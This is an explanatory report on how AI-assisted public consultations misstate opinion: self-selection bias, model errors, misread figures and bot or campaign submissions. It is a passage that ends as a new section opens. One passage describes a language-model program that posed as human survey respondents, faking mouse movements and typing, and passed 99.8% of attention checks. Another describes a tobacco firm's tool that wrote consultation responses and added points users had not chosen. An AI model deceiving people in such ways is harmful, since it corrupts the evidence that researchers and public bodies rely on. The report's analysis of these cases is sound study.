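# How AI-assisted public deliberation can fail: non-representative data, model error and misread results

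## What is AI-assisted public deliberation, and at which points can it fail?

In AI-assisted public deliberation, machine-learning software helps to collect, route, group, sort or summarise the public's views on a collective decision. The body that runs the process, called the convener, is often a city council or ministry but can also be a political party or company. The convener chooses the question and the software's settings, invites people to take part, and afterwards receives a report to work from, such as a map of opinion groups or a ranked list of topics.

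Conveners turn to software largely because of the volume of submissions. In 2019 the French government's national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through an online platform, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The program Arlequin AI clustered them. In Britain, the study reports, analysing a consultation with 30,000 responses by hand takes 25 analysts three months on average. At that rate, one analyst would need nearly 400 years to analyse the French submissions.

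### Four ways of asking the public

Political theorists use "deliberation" to mean something narrower than gathering opinions. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a respectful and thoughtful exchange of arguments aimed at a collective judgment. The paper lists four dimensions: participants give reasons, respond to one another, have the same opportunity to take part, and stay civil. Three older methods of finding out what the public thinks help to show how far an online process meets that standard and what we can conclude from its results.

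In an opinion poll, a polling firm picks a sample meant to mirror the population and asks everyone in it the same questions. Because the firm chooses the respondents rather than letting people volunteer, the result can support a statement about the whole population, such as "about 44% of adults favour the plan", within a margin of error. But respondents hear no evidence or counter-arguments before they answer, and they usually cannot add an option that the questionnaire lacks.

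A public consultation is usually open to anyone who wants to reply. The OECD treats it as the middle level of participation, between information, where government tells people things, and engagement, where citizens help to set the agenda. In a consultation the government has already defined the issue, citizens comment, and the government should report back on the outcome. Because respondents select themselves, the number of objections is a poor guide to how many people object. But a single reply from a wheelchair user or a haulage firm can expose a flaw in a draft that no poll would have found.

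Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery. The convener draws a small group at random, adjusted to resemble the population in age, sex and other traits, and gives the members time to learn, hear different sides and write recommendations. In Deschutes County, Oregon, in late 2024, organisers sent letters to 12,500 residents and chose 30 delegates, who met over two weekends and produced 23 recommendations on youth homelessness. Such a result is evidence of what a cross-section of the public might conclude after studying a question, which can differ a good deal from what the public thinks today. However, thirty is a small number, and people can ignore the letter. The OECD notes that researchers still debate how well this kind of lottery represents society.

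Online deliberation borrows from all of these. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) calls the platforms for it collective dialogue systems and places them somewhere between surveys and focus groups. Thousands of people can take part at once, writing in their own words and reacting to what others wrote, and the software then assembles an overall picture. More than 18,000 people joined one such exercise in Finland in 2024. Participants vote on each other's comments but cannot reply in a thread, and Goldberg and colleagues therefore warn that aggregating opinions is only one part of deliberation. Measured against the four dimensions, these platforms are weak on giving reasons and responding to others. When anyone can join, self-selection also limits the result, just as it does in a consultation. The result can show which views exist among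 the participants and which views go together, but not what share of the population holds them.

Conveners also combine methods, and reports of the results then need to distinguish between the groups that took part. Germany's Forum Against Fakes, a 2024 process about disinformation, paired an assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens with online consultations in which, according to the OECD, nearly 424,000 people took part and cast more than 1.5 million votes. Only the assembly's members were randomly selected, so it would be wrong to credit the final recommendations to "a representative 424,000 citizens".

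### Votes on statements, and free text

Most software for AI-assisted public deliberation is one of two types. The first type analyzes votes, and its best-known example is Polis, an open-source platform. Participants see a prompt, then click agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, one at a time. They can also write statements for others to vote on. The prompt in one demonstration was how a $15 minimum wage would affect Seattle, and statements were limited to 140 characters. The convener supplies some seed statements in advance so that the first participants have something to vote on. The software places people who voted alike in the same opinion group, then displays the statements typical of each group and those that find support across groups.

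Large conversations collect far more statements than anyone will read, so most participants never vote on most of them. Some platforms fill the gaps by predicting how a person would have voted, which Goldberg and colleagues consider both promising and risky. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that these vote-based tools also have little capacity to process the content of what people write. Two people may agree with "rents are too high" for opposite reasons, and their votes will look identical.

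Some tools use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to analyse written answers. Consult, built by the UK government's AI incubator, first lists the themes in the responses to a consultation question (theme generation), then assigns each response to one or more of them (theme mapping), and presents the counts on a dashboard. In 2025 its developers tried it on a Scottish government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where it identified themes well but had difficulty noticing missing ones. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and the OECD estimates that using Consult on all of them would save £20 million and 75,000 hours of work annually. A commercial product, Insights, did similar work for the city of Cambridge in 2024, and the council's consultation team estimated that it halved the time needed to analyse written contributions. The two families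 of tools are also merging, since several groups now use language models to summarise the results of voting platforms.

Nobody has properly measured how widely AI is used in public deliberation. The OECD study rests on 50 cases from 22 countries, which its staff found by desk research, and it sorts them into nine types of use. One is sense-making, the sorting and summarising just described. The others are chatbots that guide participants, translation, transcription, moderation, facilitation of live discussions, simulation of a policy's effects, help with writing information material, and "participation architecture", meaning platforms designed as a whole for constructive dialogue. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that co-financed the study, published a companion brief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026). It counts 15 cases of sense-making,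 nine of chatbots and eight of translation, which leaves 18 for the other six types. The types overlap. For example, the OECD discusses Polis under participation architecture, although Polis groups opinions, which is clearly also sense-making.

Of the 50 cases, 32 were pilots or one-off initiatives, and most took place at the local level. The OECD cautions that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. A search of this kind finds only projects that somebody wrote about, so the counts show what governments are trying but not how often ordinary consultations use a language model. An earlier OECD collection of 200 government uses of AI has the same limit. In that collection, 29 uses concerned participation and open government, more than any other function except public services.

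### From invitation to decision in an imagined city

Suppose a city with 200,000 adults is thinking of closing Market Street, its main shopping street, to cars. Council officers settle on the question "How should Market Street change?" and write twenty seed statements. They announce the consultation on the council's website, in libraries and through neighbourhood associations. Over four weeks, 4,000 people take part. Each votes on the statements that the software selects for them, under a rule known as routing, and some add statements of their own. A moderator removes abuse and near-duplicates. Fifteen hundred participants also write in a comment box.

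When the consultation closes, one program sorts the voters into opinion groups, and a language model drafts a list of themes and assigns the comments to them. An officer writes a six-page report from both outputs, and the press office shortens it to a headline and three paragraphs. The councillors then vote, though only some of them have read the report.

A problem at any stage of this chain can make the final picture of public opinion wrong.

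A data failure occurs when the input does not represent the people it is taken to represent, either because of who took part or because some participants were fake. Suppose 20,000 of the city's adults live in the centre, where 80% favour the closure, and 180,000 live further out, where 40% do. Across the whole city, 44% are in favour. But the neighbourhood associations are strongest in the centre, and half of the 4,000 participants come from there. If the participants from each area think as their neighbours do, the consultation will show 60% in favour. It will therefore report majority support that does not exist in the city, even though every vote is genuine and the software has counted them all correctly.

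In a model failure, the input is sound but the method or its code produces a wrong or arbitrary output. For example, 180 of the 1,500 comments might come from shopkeepers worried about lorry deliveries, and the language model might file them under "parking". The report would then name parking as the leading concern and omit deliveries. The council would offer a new car park, which wouldn't solve the shopkeepers' delivery problem.

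An interpretation failure occurs when the software computes an output correctly, but someone reads it with too much confidence or without the context needed to understand it. One seed statement in the consultation was "Market Street should be safer for children", and 1,001 of the 1,100 people who voted on it agreed. The press office then writes that nine in ten participants back the closure. The proportion is right, but those people voted on safety, and some of them may want a zebra crossing instead of a closure.

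### Why the stage matters

Different people are in a position to catch these errors. To find a data failure, whoever handled the invitations, ideally with help from a survey statistician, has to compare the participants' ages and neighborhoods with the city's and check whether three hundred accounts appeared within the same hour. This depends on records that the convener must start keeping before the first vote. An analyst can find the lost comments about deliveries by reading a sample of all the comments before looking at the model's output. A random hundred would contain about twelve on deliveries, enough to notice. The headline needs an editor who compares it with the wording of the statement. The programmer who could have explained the number is seldom present when the press office writes.

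A check late in the process can't repair an error that entered early. A second analyst who recounts the Market Street votes will get 60% again, and a better language model will more accurately describe the comments of the same 4,000 unrepresentative people. Reweighting is a partial exception. If the council recorded where participants live, a statistician can weight the outer districts by their actual population and get 44%. This works in the invented city because its participants think like their neighbours. In a real city, the few people from the outer districts who take part may differ from their neighbours in ways that their addresses don't reveal. Early checks don't prevent late errors either, since a press office can misread results from a perfect sample as easily as those from a poor one.

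The line between problems of data and problems of interpretation is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the report had said "60% of the 4,000 people who took part", the statement would have been true, but the council still would not know what the city wants. Careful wording can't supply the views of the people who are missing, so this counts as a problem of data. Slanted questions count as a problem of interpretation, because people really did give those answers and the error comes when someone quotes them without the question.

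### How the OECD sorts the risks

The OECD's chapter on risks sorts them into five groups: ethical risks, operational risks, exclusion, public resistance, and the risk of inaction, meaning the harm from not adopting useful tools. The groups cover more than this report does, because they address what might go wrong for a government that uses AI in its dealings with citizens. Several of the risks, such as privacy breaches, surveillance and public distrust after earlier scandals, can do serious harm even when the picture of public opinion is accurate. The risks that involve an inaccurate picture are spread across three of the five groups.

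| Risk in the OECD chapter | OECD group | Stage at which the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Floods of misleading generated contributions | Ethical | Data |
| AI-drafted consensus statements that flatten disagreement into a middle option | Ethical | Model |
| Officials who accept AI output without scrutiny | Operational | Model if the output is wrong, interpretation if it is right but they read too much into it |
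| People without internet access or digital skills who stay away | Exclusion | Data |
| Poor processing of contributions in less common languages | Exclusion | Model |

Sorting by type of harm helps a government draw up general safeguards. It is less useful to an official who doubts a particular result, because it groups fake contributions with oversimplified summaries, although the first problem requires checking the participants and the second requires checking the software. The same problem can also be placed in different groups. The OECD lists the replacement of citizens by simulated ones under exclusion, while the Bertelsmann Stiftung brief, a condensed version of the same study, lists it under ethics.

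Comparisons need care with the word "data", which can mean the material used to train a model or the comments residents submit. An earlier OECD list of six risks, from 2025, began with "inadequate or skewed data in AI systems", and the 2026 chapter likewise warns of incomplete data embedded in models and tools. Much of that concern is about training data. If a language model misreads comments in Welsh because it was trained on too little Welsh, the residents' comments are sound and the fault is in the model. In the Market Street consultation, the skew came from the neighbourhood associations' mailing lists, so checking the model's training data would not have revealed it.

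## How far can a self-selected crowd misstate public opinion?

The neighbourhood associations' mailing lists skewed the result of the Market Street consultation, but enthusiasm alone can also skew a result. Suppose that in another city of 200,000 adults, half support a plan and half oppose it. The supporters are keener, so 3.33% of them take part in the council's online consultation, against 1.67% of the opponents. The council hears from 3,333 supporters and 1,667 opponents, and it reports 66.7% support. That is 16.7 points too high, although every vote is genuine. A random sample of 5,000 residents would have had a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

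A small difference in participation can produce an error of this size. More than 96% of supporters and more than 98% of opponents did not take part, so most people in either camp would look indifferent to an official.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any such count is the product of three quantities:

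error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the participants' average minus the population's average, and f is the share of the population that took part. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's opinions differ. It is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, and 0 if everyone agrees, in which case a single participant would be enough. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion across the whole population, including everyone who stayed away.

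The formula needs no assumption about how people came to take part. Each resident has a participation score, 1 for taking part and 0 for staying away, and an opinion score, 1 for support and 0 for opposition. The participants' average opinion is the population average of the product of the two scores, divided by f. Subtracting the population's average opinion leaves the covariance of the two scores divided by f. The covariance equals the correlation between the scores times their two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the participation score is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these and simplifying gives the formula.

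In the imagined city f is 0.025, so √((1 − f)/f) is 6.24. Residents who both support the plan and take part make up 0.01667 of the population. If support made no difference to participation, they would make up 0.0125. The difference is the covariance, and dividing it by the standard deviations of participation (0.156) and support (0.5) gives a ρ of 0.0534. Then 0.0534 × 6.24 × 0.5 is 0.167, the council's 16.7 points.

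A random sample of nine people has a standard error of 0.5/√9, which is also 16.7 points. The 5,000 volunteers therefore provide about as much evidence of what the city thinks as nine residents chosen at random.

### Why more participants do not cure the error

If the council advertises harder and doubles both participation rates, 10,000 people take part, but support is still 66.7%. A careless analyst would now report a margin of error of 1.0 points instead of 1.4. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

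In this example, doubling the number of participants leaves the error unchanged. √((1 − f)/f) shrinks as f grows, but ρ rises from 0.053 to 0.076 because the same imbalance in enthusiasm now affects twice as many people, and the two changes cancel out. Even if ρ stayed at 0.053, the council would need about 157,000 people, almost four-fifths of the city, to reduce the error to 1.4 points.

For a yes-or-no question, it is often easier to consider how many times likelier supporters are than opponents to take part. If the population is evenly split, a ratio of 1.2 produces 55% support among participants, a ratio of 1.5 produces 60%, and a ratio of 3 produces 75%. These percentages don't depend on the size of the population. For the same ratio, the correlation ρ shrinks as a smaller share of the population takes part, so ρ can be tiny even when the distortion is large.

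Researchers can measure ρ for elections because the official count gives the true figure. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, he calculated, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

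Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 adults. The 4,035 respondents in California predicted Trump's vote share about as accurately as 13 randomly drawn people would have. Across all the states, the equivalent random sample ranged only from 12 to 22 people, although the actual samples ranged from 85 to 4,222. These calculations include respondents who did not vote, which makes the survey look slightly less accurate, but non-voters explain little of the error. The typical state error was 12 points among confirmed voters and 13 among all respondents.

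The pattern also appears outside elections. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of first-dose vaccination in India with official records from 2021. Both surveys overstated the rate, and the one with about 25,000 respondents was further off than the other, a designed survey of about 2,700.

Meng points out that the identity applies only where the recorded answers can be trusted, so it leaves out errors from badly worded questions. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier critique of very large surveys, adds that ρ does not help to judge whether a survey can track trends. This objection is fair, because if the same sort of people volunteer every month, a survey may get the level of support wrong but its rise or fall right. In Austin, Texas, in 2020, however, the mix of people taking part changed over time.

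### Austin: did opinion change, or did different people turn up?

In May 2020 Austin's budget office invited residents to rebalance the city budget on a website designed by a Stanford research team. Participants could move money between 11 services in steps of $250,000, but they could not cut any service by more than 5% or change the total. On 25 May a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. Until then, fewer than 100 people a day had been responding. By early June more than 1,000 a day were responding, and most of the 37,006 responses arrived within about two weeks. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) compared the participants before and after the surge with census estimates for the city.

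| | 1–29 May | 29 May–6 June | City residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 3% | 30% | 11% |
| Aged 25–34 | 28% | 46% | 23% |
| Renters | 36% | 66% | 50% |
| Household income under $35,000 | 12% | 23% | 23% |
| Want a smaller police budget | 43% | 93% | Unknown |

In some ways the new crowd resembled Austin more closely than the old one did. Its share of low-income participants now matched the city's, but its share of young people was far higher.

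Gelauff and Goel reweighted the responses by age, home ownership or race to match the city, and a similar swing remained. They also checked for mass fake submissions and found no sign of any. A year later, 1,525 people answered a redesigned version of the exercise. They were similar in age, income and housing to the participants of early May 2020, but 33% wanted a significant cut in police funding and 28% a significant increase. In a follow-up survey of about 200 people, 40% said their ideal police force had become smaller over the previous year or two, and 25% said it had become larger. Gelauff and Goel conclude that opinion really changed.

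Some of the 50-point swing probably came from people changing their minds, but the evidence is weaker than the study's conclusion. Reweighting by age gives the right answer only if the young people who took part think like the young people who did not. In the first week of June 2020, a 22-year-old who was angry about policing had much more reason to open a budget website than one who wasn't, and Twitter users were sharing screenshots of it. The follow-up survey relied on people's memories of what they used to think, and its respondents had volunteered twice. The 2021 exercise also started from a police budget that the city had already changed. Gelauff and Goel infer from the answer patterns that turnout among people who wanted substantial cuts was much higher in 2020 than in 2021. It seems likely that this difference in turnout also contributed to the swing, but the study doesn't show how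 much came from turnout and how much from changed minds.

The budget result depended on which weeks of responses were counted. When the researchers combined the responses from before the surge into a single budget, it was identical to the city's proposal. The later responses produced a police cut of about 3%, or $13 million. The city then announced a cut of $11 million. The council approved a larger one, but reversed most of it in 2021 after a new state law penalised cities that cut police budgets.

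### Bowling Green and California: participants against residents

Austin at least recorded who its participants were. In February and March 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, held one of the largest AI-assisted consultations in the United States, in which participants used Polis to submit and vote on ideas for the next 25 years. According to the official report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 "local residents" cast 1,034,868 votes, and the organisers stored no demographic data.

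Bowling Green has 75,388 people, with a median age of 28.7 and a poverty rate of 25.6%, according to Data USA's *Bowling Green, KY*, and 14% of them were born outside the country. No comparable figures are available for the participants. Some may not even have been residents, since the site invited anyone who lives, works or spends time in Warren County, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* puts turnout at the equivalent of one in ten Bowling Green residents, but this compares participants from the whole county with the population of one city in it. Even if turnout really was one in ten, a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between taking part and holding a given opinion would shift the result on an evenly split question by 7.5 percentage points.

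Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that, during the consultation, one of the organisers said it was difficult to determine who was missing without demographic information. The organiser's team was trying to reach rural residents, immigrants and people from varied economic backgrounds. Asking for no personal details protects privacy and makes it easier to join, but it also means that nobody can find out whether the outreach worked. Warren County has since built a long-term plan partly on the results, and its *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) credits the ideas to "nearly 8,000 residents".

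The state programme Engaged California began with a pilot on recovery from the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. According to its page *LA aligns on recovery plans*, the organisers invited more than 3,000 people, and participants cast 3,977 votes on 19 policy options. That is an average of 209 votes per option. The page describes the result as "community-wide agreement" but does not compare the voters with the population of the burned areas. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) judged that the pilot had reasonable success in reaching diverse residents but had not yet achieved a truly representative mix. Weinberg gives no figures, and the Carnegie Endowment, which published the assessment, was a partner in the project.

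In 2026 the programme invited all Californians to give their views on artificial intelligence. Its online tool collected participants' age, gender, race and ethnicity, according to Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026), so officials can make the comparison that Bowling Green can't. But the public summary, Engaged California's *What we heard*, mentions only an effort to get answers from diverse groups. It reports just over 2,700 participants, roughly one for every 5,900 people who voted in California in 2024. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), based on material from the governor's office, opens with the finding that Californians want a say in how AI is built, used and governed. That may well be true, but people who don't want a say rarely fill in a form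 offering them one, so nearly all participants would hold this opinion whatever other Californians think.

### What the remedies can repair

Random invitation directly pushes ρ toward zero. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. In a city of 200,000, a genuine random draw typically keeps ρ within about 0.002 of zero, compared with 0.053 in the imagined consultation.

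However, a council can randomise only the invitations, because people decide whether to accept. If it writes to 5,000 residents, and 20% of supporters but only 10% of opponents accept, the result is again 66.7% support. High acceptance limits such gaps. If 62% of supporters and 58% of opponents accepted, the result would be 51.7%. Conveners therefore have good reason to pay participants and help with childcare, as Weinberg recommends, though public agencies sometimes face limits on paying people directly. Payment can attract people without strong feelings about the topic, who are seldom well represented among volunteers.

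California has already held a deliberation with a more careful sample. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes an event with more than 700 scientifically selected residents and two control groups, only one of which saw the video briefing. Comparing the groups helps separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing, but it can't show what people who declined to take part would have said. In May 2026, while Engaged California's survey on AI was open to everyone, an opinion piece in the Miami Herald described video discussions planned for June among "a random and representative set of people". Whether such a group can represent the state depends on whom the organisers draw it from. A random sample of people who had answered an open survey, for example, would represent only those volunteers.

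A cheaper method is to use quotas, where the convener sets targets for age, sex and district and recruits until each is full. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, explain the reasoning with a textbook example: a researcher can estimate the average length of people's right arms by choosing people whose left arms are of average length. This works because the two lengths are closely correlated. Age and district are much weaker predictors of opinions about a police budget or a street closure.

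A convener can also fill quotas from a commercial panel, whose members are generally paid to answer surveys on many subjects. The street closure is not why they signed up, which removes one source of bias, but others can remain. In the survey that Chooi studied, the organisers drew a random target group from census data and then matched each member with the most similar person in the pool held by YouGov, a polling company. Before weighting, the matched sample still understated support for Trump.

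Weighting recovered the true figure for Market Street, but it corrects only for measured traits. In the city where supporters were twice as likely to take part, suppose that both this gap and the level of support were the same among young and old, renters and owners. The participants would then match the census on age and housing, so weighting on those traits would change nothing and the council would still report 66.7%. A close demographic match is therefore weak evidence that participants' opinions match the public's.

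Weights also become unstable when a group is nearly absent. In Austin's 2020 exercise, people aged 55 and over made up 3.5% of respondents but 20% of residents, so each of their responses would have to count nearly six times. Analysts must also choose which traits to weight by. Chooi cites an experiment in which different reasonable weightings of the same raw poll led to very different forecasts.

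Past errors can help correct new estimates if they repeat. Chooi cut the typical state-level error in estimates of Trump's 2024 support from 13 points to 5 by using the average ρ from 2016. A council that has never been able to check a consultation against a referendum has no past ρ to use. It could instead offer a stronger incentive to a random subset of the people it invites and see whether the extra recruits answer differently. Some researchers propose using a model to predict what the absent people would have said, but these predictions are guesses that also need checking.

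A convener should still publish who was missing, so that readers can at least see the measurable gaps. The most useful record would show how many people the convener invited, how many in each group accepted, and how the participants compare with the census. AB 2103, a bill in the California Legislature, would require reports on each Engaged California deliberation to include participants' demographics and how the organisers identified them.

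### What should "representative" mean?

How serious a gap is depends on what the convener meant by "representative". Chasalow and Levy trace the disagreement over the term to the 1890s, when the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed studying a country through an "approximate miniature" of it. One critic replied that calculation could not replace the observation of facts. By the 1920s the argument was about how to choose the miniature. People still use "representative" to mean a proportionate match, broad coverage or inclusion more generally.

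On the proportionate view, each group and opinion should have the same share of the participants as of the population. Any claim about what percentage of residents support something depends on this match, which also fits the democratic idea that everyone counts equally. But small groups can be left out. If 1% of residents use wheelchairs, a random assembly of 30 has a 74% chance of including no wheelchair users.

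A convener who wants a full range of views would include wheelchair users, even if they then made up a tenth of the room. Bowling Green's outreach to immigrants and rural residents had a similar aim. This approach suits a convener who is looking for problems and ideas. But the convener has to decide which differences matter, and one immigrant's views may not match those of other immigrants.

A sample can include a wide range of people and still be used to estimate percentages for the whole population. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a population into groups and sample each at random. The organiser can invite more people from a small group than its share of the population, provided the chances of selection are known, and give each of them less weight when calculating percentages. Neyman required the sampling method to be representative, so the participants did not have to match the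 population's proportions.

Giving extra weight to the people most affected is harder to reconcile with equal numbers, because it rests on a moral claim that some people's views should count for more. Gelauff and Goel note that reweighting votes would generally be unacceptable in an election but is possible in an advisory exercise, and they leave open how to do it. The argument for extra weight is that people who bear the consequences have more at stake and often know more. But it is difficult to decide who those people are, since a police budget, for example, affects both the people officers stop and the people who call for help.

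Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* explains that the Los Angeles pilot was for people affected by the fires. That was a reasonable choice for a plan to rebuild their neighbourhoods. Burying power lines was the most popular of the 19 options, with 92% average support. In the earlier round, one participant had asked for buried lines without passing the cost on to consumers. Electricity customers outside the burned areas might have to help pay for the work, but the pilot did not set out to ask them.

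## How do bots and organised campaigns distort the input, and what stops them?

The people who took part in Austin and Los Angeles may have differed from their neighbours, but nearly all of them were presumably real people. Some consultations also receive entries that don't come from real people, or thousands of entries from a single sender, and the best-documented example is British.

### The UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping

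In October 2023 the UK government and the devolved administrations opened an eight-week consultation on phasing out tobacco sales and reducing vaping among young people. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), it drew 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care rejected 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots (automated programs) and analysed the remaining 27,921. Among those who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions on sale and supply and 18% did not. In a separate question, 69% agreed that the restriction should be a ban.

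Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, public-health researchers at Edinburgh and Bath, examined the episode in the journal Tobacco Control in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the paper, they calculate that 81.3% of responses would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted them all. About four in five of the genuine responses, though, were in favour. Over 99.9% of the flagged entries were objections, and adding the 18% of roughly 27,000 genuine responses that also objected gives about 95,600 objections out of 118,000, or 81%.

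Whoever sent the entries used far more than they needed. About 17,000 fake objections would have cancelled the supporters' lead, and a smaller batch spread over eight weeks might have attracted less attention.

The department looked for data that did not fit the path a person takes when filling in the form by hand. Many of the entries were also duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses, which identify internet connections. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of industry lobbying, notes that the consultation had 71 questions. But 90,833 of the flagged entries answered only three, and the same number said the respondent had heard about the consultation on social media. It is very hard to believe that 90,000 people independently responded in this way, though one busy person might well answer only three questions.

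The evidence shows automation but not AI, although several headlines blamed AI, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the department's reply to the researchers, every flagged entry contained only multiple-choice answers, with no free text. A short script can tick three boxes 90,000 times, and programmers could write such scripts long before chatbots existed. Somebody may have used a language model to write the script, but nothing published suggests it.

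The damage was also limited because the bots left the comment boxes empty. The department analysed individuals' written comments with topic modelling, software that groups responses by their wording, and officials then named the themes. Ninety thousand responses without comments could not have changed those themes. If the bot responses had not been caught, an attentive official would have seen 81% opposition next to comments that mostly supported restrictions. A sender with a language model could remove that warning sign by generating comments that match the bots' answers.

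Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's flagging. The department refused their first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It refused a narrower request because it considered the metadata and demographic data exempt from disclosure, but eventually released a summary table and a file of response content. Nobody outside government can therefore tell how many real people's responses the department removed. Even a fair number of mistakes would not change the main result much, though. If the department had wrongly removed 1,000 genuine objectors, the true level of support among respondents would have been about 77% instead of 79.6%.

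The sender is also unknown. Maani and Gilmore say the entries suggest a coordinated campaign and that this fits the tobacco industry's past behaviour, but they do not attribute them to anyone. In the UK government report, 64% of respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry favoured restrictions on disposable vapes, which complicates the suspicion. The group had at most 307 people, and companies may say one thing openly and do another covertly. But firms that sell disposables had a more direct interest in the question, and the department did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

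Removing the bots did not make the remaining responses representative. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who remained, compared with 26% of the population. As with any self-selected count, the 79.6% can't be assumed to hold for the population as a whole.

### Campaigns that send text

Written comments sent in large numbers are harder to judge. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered"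 platform for advocacy campaigns. A public affairs consultant had hired the company.

The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two had sent a message and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Staff also found messages sent under different names from a single CiviClick address, and one message thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had drafted.

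These findings are disturbing, but they do not show that most of the 20,000 emails were fake. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, three out of five is compatible with anything from 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people in the region, so all 20,000 emails could be real if about 4% of those people agreed to send one. It is also unclear whether the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that it did, but confirms that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages.

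It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly had an influence. But the consultant counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge.

A similar dispute followed near San Francisco. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites a newspaper's finding that at least ten people's names appeared on emails to the Bay Area's air regulator without their consent. ("Astroturf" is a campaign disguised as a grassroots movement.) Green later reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid a software company that uses AI, and that at least 85 letters had come from that company.

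The European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules, which received about 88,000 responses in a month, provides better evidence of machine-written text. Journalists at the Dutch broadcaster NOS and the investigative platform Pointer ran more than 65,000 of the responses, from 15 countries, through the AI-text detector Pangram. It classified 35% as almost certainly written entirely by AI. The share was 71% among the 786 Dutch responses, according to Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*.

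The investigators linked most of these texts to Your Voice Your Choice, a tool run by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that led customers to it. Customers entered whether they smoked, which products they used and which aspects of the rules mattered to them, and the tool wrote a first-person response for them to submit. Only one of the 11 aspects they could choose from favoured stricter regulation, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The journalists also found at least 50 responses in which the tool had added points against the rules that the user had not chosen.

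Philip Morris replied that users kept full control and could edit the text or decide not to send it. Even if so, people often leave a finished draft unchanged, especially when they are on a phone in a shop. In the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve (2026), in *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, objected that such tools turn citizens into a conduit for a company's commercial position. The motion also named British American Tobacco as a user of such tools. The Dutch advertising watchdog later reprimanded Philip Morris for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising (DutchNews, *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*), but that ruling does not settle how the Commission should count the responses.

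### Language models as survey respondents

Bots can also distort surveys, including those run on the commercial panels that a convener may use to avoid the bias of an open website. Panels pay their members, so someone can earn more by using a bot to fill in the questionnaires.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested how well a program built around a language model could pass as a human survey respondent. The program kept its answers consistent with an assigned demographic profile, imitated mouse movements and typed open-ended answers one key at a time, with typing errors. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, the trick questions that survey firms use to catch careless or automated respondents.

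A few such respondents can matter in a close race. In a poll of 1,500 people, a lead of one point is 15 people, so 16 extra fake supporters of the trailing candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The experiment shows what one person could do, not how many panel members are already fake. But it undermines checks that rely on questions only a human can answer, and language models have improved since.

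### Impersonation, templates, AI help and attacks on the software

These cases have been lumped together as "AI bots flooding consultations", but a convener needs to treat them differently.

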